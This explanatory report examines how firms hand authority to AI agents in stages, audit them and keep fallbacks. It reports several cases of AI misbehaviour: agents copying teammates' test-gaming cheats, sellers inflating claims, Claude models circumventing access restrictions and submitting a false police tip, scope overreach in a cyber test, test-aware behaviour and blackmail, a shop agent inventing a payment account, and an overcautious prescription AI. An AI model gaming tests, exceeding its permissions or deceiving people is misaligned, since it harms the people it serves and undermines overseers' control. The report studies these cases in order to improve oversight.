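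Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". Warnings worked better before the earlier cheat was accepted. After an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the earlier cheat had no label and 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

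Vaid also planted single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

In the experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem than agents that had started with an empty record (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. These results suggest that a firm can contain the problem by starting each task with a fresh agent and deleting rejected work from shared records instead of labelling it. The firm should also choose who checks each agent, rather than let the agent influence the choice. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which applies principal-agent theory to long-lived AI agents, acknowledges that one of its results fails if the agent can influence which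 check it faces.

The percentages won't carry over to a refund desk. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest work could never pass the faulty test, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to copy a teammate. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the vendor is a poor guide to how a model will behave. The firm has to test the AI agents together, in the arrangement it plans to use, because good results from one agent working alone don't show how a team will behave.

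### More than one principal

Economic models of delegation assume that whoever assigns a decision right also controls it. A firm that rents an AI agent shares control with the provider of the AI model, which decides when to update the model and what the agent will refuse to do. Economists use the term "residual control" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. The firm has this right over its own data and permissions, but the provider has it over the AI model.

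Park calls this "stacked delegation" and notes that the firm's managers remain responsible for decisions whose limits someone else sets. Park also points out that if the provider restricts a model more tightly to prevent harmful recommendations, it narrows the range of legitimate ones too.

A provider's update can move decisions between the AI agent and people without anyone at the firm choosing to. Suppose the refund agent passes 5% of its 400 daily claims to a person, and 9% after an update. Those 16 extra claims take 96 minutes a day at six minutes each. If the share instead falls to 1%, the agent decides 16 claims a day that used to go to a person, and the register is wrong. The firm should ask for notice of updates in its contract and rerun its tests after each one.

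The user, the platform, outside services and regulators also influence an AI agent, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* notes that their aims may conflict. It treats an agent's effective authority as whatever both internal and external rules allow. If the firm permits refunds up to $200 but its payment processor lets software send only $150, the agent's real limit is $150. That limit doesn't determine whose interests the agent follows within it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which AI agents shopped online for principals with competing aims. In that experiment, strong adherence to a model's earlier training could override what the immediate user wanted.

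Outsiders with no authority can also influence an AI agent through what it reads. Hadfield and Koh mention manipulation by third parties as one way an AI agent's purchases could stop reflecting its owner's preferences. *Toolflation* (2026) studies a market in which AI agents sell software tools to other AI agents. The sellers made bigger and bigger claims as they rewrote their own descriptions over many rounds, although their instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. The name compares this to monetary inflation because each claim means less as more of them circulate.

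Suppose an AI purchasing agent is choosing between two suppliers. One delivers 95% of orders on time and reports that figure accurately. The other delivers 88% on time but claims 97%. If the agent relies on both claims, it picks the second supplier, and the firm gets 70 more late deliveries per 1,000 orders. A human buyer might believe the claim too, but might also remember the last late delivery. The firm can give the agent its records of past deliveries and let it use suppliers' descriptions only to draw up a list of candidates. Where the firm has no such records and outsiders write most of what the agent reads, a person should approve the choice.

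### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes AI agents exceeding the authority people had given them. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. They also got around limits on their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

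Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, but the website contained no description. Police said that their system marked the tip as spam and that nobody investigated it.

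*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the gap in Claude's instructions. They told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The list was an incomplete contract, and Claude didn't fill the gap as most people would. A temporary worker with the same list would have known not to invent a witness.

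A longer list of banned actions might have prevented the false tip. It would have helped less in the other cases, where the agent got around a restriction. To prevent those, the firm needs limits that the agent cannot change or avoid, enforced in systems the agent doesn't control. For both problems, listing what an AI agent may do is safer than listing what it may not do. An agent that may only read pages and use search boxes has no authority to submit a police form, even if nobody anticipated that it might try.

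A firm shouldn't take an error rate from such reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the task was to break into a simulated network, and the testers had switched off the cyberattack safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models. A refund agent has much less reason to look for a way around a barrier, though handling 400 claims a day gives it many more chances to do so.

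### Are AI agents easier to control than people?

There is a good case that AI agents are easier to monitor, test and correct than human employees. A firm can record everything an AI agent reads and does, replay a decision with one fact changed, and correct every copy at once, none of which it can do with a clerk. Hadfield and Koh note that experiments on AI agents cost less than experiments on people, can be much larger, and can use realistic stakes. Vaid could change a single label in a shared record and watch how hundreds of agents reacted, while the procurement experiment in Punjab needed 600 officers and the cooperation of a government.

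Logs also let an organization search an AI's past work for a problem long after it happened, on a scale no employer could match with human staff. Anthropic did this after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

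However, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set from sessions that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. The false murder tip was also in Anthropic's logs. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it.

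Tests have a similar weakness, since they cover only situations someone thought of, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Correction works best on known faults. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on an earlier test in which models resorted to blackmail, but in later case studies it found other kinds of misbehaviour, such as altering records. The most fundamental corrections require retraining, which the provider usually controls.

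AI agents are easier than people to control in routine work, where the firm can list the likely errors, test for them and search the logs. The advantage is much less clear in rare and unfamiliar cases, because a person is more likely to recognize that something is wrong without a rule about it.

A firm that relies on its logs has to decide who reads them and how soon. The refund desk handles about 12,000 claims a month. If software flagged 2% of them, as in Anthropic's search, a person would have 240 to read each month, which would take 24 hours at six minutes each. Even with the desk's $30,000 daily limit, an error that goes unread for 72 days, as the false tip did, can cost $2.16 million.

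## Hand over authority in stages and keep the means to take it back

A firm that finds a serious error in its logs may want to take back the AI agent's right to make a decision, as firms have always been able to do with employees. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argue that a boss can overturn any decision subordinates make, so a firm only lends them decision rights. It can give up a decision right permanently only by selling the part of the business that the right belongs to.

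A boss can still promise not to interfere, which encourages the subordinate to look harder for good projects. No court will enforce the promise, so the boss will keep it only if losing some of the subordinate's effort would outweigh the gain from interfering.

Suppose a buyer saves the firm an extra $200 a month because the head of purchasing has promised to accept the buyer's choices. One month, overruling the buyer would save $3,000 but end the extra effort. If there is a 5% chance each month that one of them leaves, they can expect to work together for another 19 months. The extra effort over that time is worth $3,800, so the head of purchasing should keep the promise. If the chance is 10%, they can expect only nine more months, worth $1,800, and the head of purchasing will overrule the buyer. A buyer who foresees this won't make the extra effort.

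An AI agent needs no such promise, because authority doesn't normally make it work harder. But the firm's promises to the people around the agent still matter. Suppose a bakery chain tells its store managers that they will always set the price of new breads, asks them to explain each override, and then uses the explanations to hand that decision to the agent. The managers will stop explaining their overrides. The chain can avoid this by announcing beforehand which results would move a decision to the agent and which would move it back.

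### Four stages

| Stage | What the AI agent does | What people do | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs beside | Decides every claim, but nothing follows | Decide as before, without seeing its answer | How often it is wrong on real claims |
| Proposes | Recommends a decision | Approve or change it | Whether reviewers catch its errors |
| Acts within limits | Pays valid claims up to $200, with a 24-hour delay | Check each payment and decide the rest | What goes wrong when it uses the payment system |
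| Acts alone | Settles every claim the law lets it settle, under a daily total | Check a random sample | Whether its error rate is changing |

The first stage can't show how customers respond to the agent, because they hear only from the clerk. If the agent had refused a customer, that customer might have sent a second photograph, or a doctored one.

The second stage should be short, since reviewers tend to check less as they get used to good proposals. Evidence for promotion has to come from blind samples, not from approvals given during this stage.

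### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the refund desk will let the agent act alone if it makes serious errors in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. So if 300 checked cases contain no serious errors, the desk can conclude at 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To find how many clean cases another limit requires, the desk can divide three by that limit. A 0.1% limit requires about 3,000.

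An error doesn't have to end the trial, but it makes the sample larger:

| Serious errors found | Cases needed for 1% | Cases needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The desk has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it plans on 300 cases but would extend the trial to 475 after finding one error, an agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

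The test also fails many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

At six minutes and $4 per check, checking 300 cases costs $1,200 and checking 3,000 costs $12,000. Whether the stricter limit is worth the money depends on what an error costs. At a 1% error rate, errors that cost $200 each add an average of $2 per claim, about the same as a quick check. If each error costs $2,000, keeping the average to $2 requires an error rate of 0.1%.

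These numbers hold only if a check finds every serious error. If it finds only half of them, the desk needs twice as many clean cases. The desk should also spread those cases over many days, because an AI agent's errors tend to occur close together.

Moving an agent down a stage should take much less evidence than moving it up. A single serious error is a good reason to move it down while someone investigates. In the last stage, the size of the audit sample determines how soon the firm notices a problem. Suppose the desk audits 20 of its 400 claims a day and the error rate jumps to 5%. Three days of audits have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, but by then the agent has made about 60 errors. If the rate rises only to 1%, it takes 15 days of audits to have the same chance of catching one.

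### Why an update restarts the count

The 3,000 clean cases are evidence about the version of the model that handled them. A new version may do better on average but fail on a kind of claim that the old one settled correctly. A change to the agent's instructions, tools or confidence cut-off may have the same effect.

Restarting the checks after each model update takes a lot of time. A reviewer who does 80 proper checks a day needs 37.5 working days to check 3,000 cases. If the vendor updates the model every quarter, about every 63 working days, the agent has proven authority for only about 25 of those days.

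The desk can save time by running the new version on the 3,000 claims it has already checked. If the new version decides 120 of them differently, a person needs to review only those, which takes 12 hours. But old claims don't include this month's new products or new frauds, and someone may have used them to adjust the agent. The desk should also check a fresh sample of at least 300 before restoring full authority. A contract that lets the firm stay on the old version in the meantime would help.

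### Authority as a dial

Stages are coarse. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, instead gives the AI a weight between 0 and 1 and changes it as evidence arrives. The firm carries out a blend of the AI's recommendation and the one from a method it already trusts:

action = weight × AI's recommendation + (1 − weight) × trusted recommendation.

If the AI wants to order 1,000 blenders, the usual forecast says 600 and the weight is 0.25, the firm orders 700.

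To set the weight, the firm estimates the probability of conditions it can't observe directly, such as whether a supply disruption has begun. It updates these estimates with Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier probability of each condition by how likely the new evidence would be under that condition, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The firm then uses the policy to choose the weight that gives the best long-run result after penalties for risk, departing from the trusted method and intervening.

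One of the penalties is the weight multiplied by a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × expected loss.

Uncertainty ranges from 0, when the firm is sure, to 1, when it considers every possibility equally likely. The change in belief is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the previous one.

Suppose a disruption would cause a loss of 10 units and normal conditions would cause none. Giving the AI full authority would add 10 units of value, and the penalty for departing from the trusted method is 6 times the square of the weight. If we ignore future effects and the other penalties, the best weight is (10 − Belief-at-Risk) ÷ 12.

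| Firm's belief that there is a disruption | Belief-at-Risk | Best weight for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, unchanged | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 40%, up from 10% | 5.1 | 0.41 |
| 99%, up from 40% | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 99%, unchanged | 0.8 | 0.77 |

In the second row, the policy halves the AI's weight when trouble seems possible, as a cautious manager would, so the order falls from 916 blenders to 764. The last two rows are worrying because the AI gets most of its authority back once the firm is almost certain of a disruption. At that point the firm's uncertainty is close to zero, so Belief-at-Risk falls. The separate penalty for operational risk might prevent this, but Dixon says that a firm can substitute another risk measure, and a firm that copies the formula should do so.

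A more useful feature is that the AI can't gain authority merely by reporting more confidence. If nothing else changes, neither does the weight.

In Dixon's simulations, the policy scored better than five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly shifted decisions towards the trusted method did best. The scoring favoured policies that limit the AI's authority when risk is high, as this one is designed to do, so the result should be tested on outcomes that a firm cares about directly.

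Blending also works only for quantities, such as an order for 764 blenders. A firm can't average a decision to hire an applicant with a decision to reject them. For yes-or-no decisions, it could treat the weight as the share of cases the AI decides, which is again a way to hand over authority in stages.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The best-documented staged handover in 2026 is Utah's trial of Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions. The trial began in January under a program that waives certain rules for limited trials. Doctronic can renew about 190 common medicines, for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. It can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

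The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets out three phases of doctor review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. Then they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

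By the arithmetic above, 250 clean cases would support an error rate below 1.2%, and 1,250 would support one below 0.24%. But 250 patients spread over 190 medicines is little more than one patient per medicine, so a serious fault that affects only one heart drug could easily go undetected in both phases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the 250 as applying to each group of medicines, which would be a much better test. The agreement also lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

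Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

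The 97% figure that the company quotes is generous. Nobody sought a second opinion on the renewals that the first doctor had approved, so second opinions could only raise the AI's score. On the other hand, doctors often disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

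The AI didn't approve the remaining 28%, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. It probably should, but a looser cut-off would make it a new system, and the earlier reviews provide little evidence about the cases it would newly approve.

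Seven months in, doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The company described the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which is far weaker than the review of all 1,000 patients that the agreement calls for. Finding no errors in 100 cases would show only that the error rate is probably below about 3%.

Nonalgorithmic relays the latest figures, which the public broadcaster KUER published on 22 October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If they had reviewed 600 renewals, those 13 would be about 2%, which would exceed a 1% limit if each counted as a serious error. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

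Doctors have a more basic objection, which is that the AI may lack information it needs. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that public materials don't show whether the system has access to laboratory results, which some of the listed medicines require for safe use. An AI can't escalate a case because of a blood test it has no access to, and more reviews that find no errors won't help if the reviewers see only what the AI collected.

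Utah also neglected the people around the AI. Members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the program from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter dated 20 April, and its members called for a halt. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the program as a temporary test under strict monitoring. The state has since set up a working group with the board and removed one drug from the program's list.

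Taking this authority back would be fairly easy, because patients still have doctors who can renew their prescriptions. It would become harder if clinics came to rely on the service and stopped setting aside time for renewals.

### Shops run by AI agents

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs deliberately skipped most of the stages when they let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

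The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. None of these mistakes was large, and a rule against selling below cost would have prevented some of the worst.

Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025, in which newer models had better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed more of the improvement to the required checks than to the supervisor, which fits the earlier finding that a second AI with the same weaknesses adds little.

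A similar machine from Andon Labs ran in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom that winter, and it worked well enough while only a few people were using it. After the paper opened it to about 70 journalists, they persuaded it to give its stock away and buy a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000. The trial with a few friendly users hadn't tested the agent against people trying to take advantage of it. A firm that opens a staff-only agent to the public should treat the change as a new stage, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

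These shops used models from 2025, so their losses are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The lessons about required checks and new users will probably stay useful for longer.

### How programmers widen an agent's range

Programmers who use coding agents often hand over authority without a plan. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions of experience, the figure was over 40%.

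Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is close to the third stage. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start, so the difference doesn't show how much any one person changed.

The agent's longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was fairly smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that something besides the models' ability was behind it, such as growing trust. On statistical grounds, trust should have dropped a little after each release, since every new model starts with no record.

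Firms still keep people involved in most of this work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure covers any contribution, so it doesn't show how many changes a person properly checked.

### When taking authority back doesn't work

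A firm can cancel an AI agent's access in seconds, but its right to take back authority is of little use unless someone is still able to make the agent's decisions.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and let the staff keep them. It could do so because only a few weeks had passed, whereas a year later it would have had to recruit and train 45 people.

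Staff who stay can lose their skills. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

That is six fewer patients in every hundred, after only a few months. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Even so, a hospital that counts on its doctors to take over when the AI fails should measure how well they perform without it.

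New staff may never learn the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, reports a randomized experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered a single short session, but a clerk who joins the refund desk after the agent has taken over may never decide a claim alone.

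Some processes are too fast to hand back to people. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight had staff with the authority to intervene, but they didn't know what to switch off. Its engineers tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which set off the fault on those servers too.

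When an AI agent makes decisions too fast for people to take over, the fallback has to be another piece of software or a safe default. For example, a shop whose agent changes 50,000 prices an hour can go back to yesterday's prices. The firm also has to cancel whatever the agent has already started, such as scheduled payments, open orders and tasks it has passed to other agents.

### What a fallback costs

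People would need 40 hours to decide the refund desk's 400 daily claims, which is the work of five full-time clerks costing $1,600 a day in total. Keeping all five on standby would cancel the savings from the AI agent. Instead, the desk can have people decide 40 randomly chosen claims a day without seeing the agent's answer. This takes four hours and costs $160 a day, a tenth of the cost of five clerks, or $40,000 over 250 working days.

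Several people can stay in practice by taking turns on the same 40 claims. If the agent also decides these claims in the background, the desk gets 300 new comparisons between people and the agent every seven and a half days, which helps after an update.

Even with this arrangement, the desk couldn't run normally without the agent. If the agent were off for a week, people working four hours a day would settle 200 claims and leave 1,800 waiting, which would take 180 hours to settle. The desk would need to borrow trained staff from other departments or pay small claims automatically under a fixed rule. If no staff had kept practicing and the desk needed six weeks to hire and train new clerks, 12,000 claims would be waiting when they started.

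The only way to know whether a fallback works is to use it. Once a quarter, the desk can switch the agent off for a day without warning the clerks. It should record how long the agent kept acting after the order to stop, how many claims went unanswered, and how often the clerks were wrong. If the clerks' error rate has risen from 3% to 8% of claims, the desk needs to give them more practice before it gives the agent more decisions.
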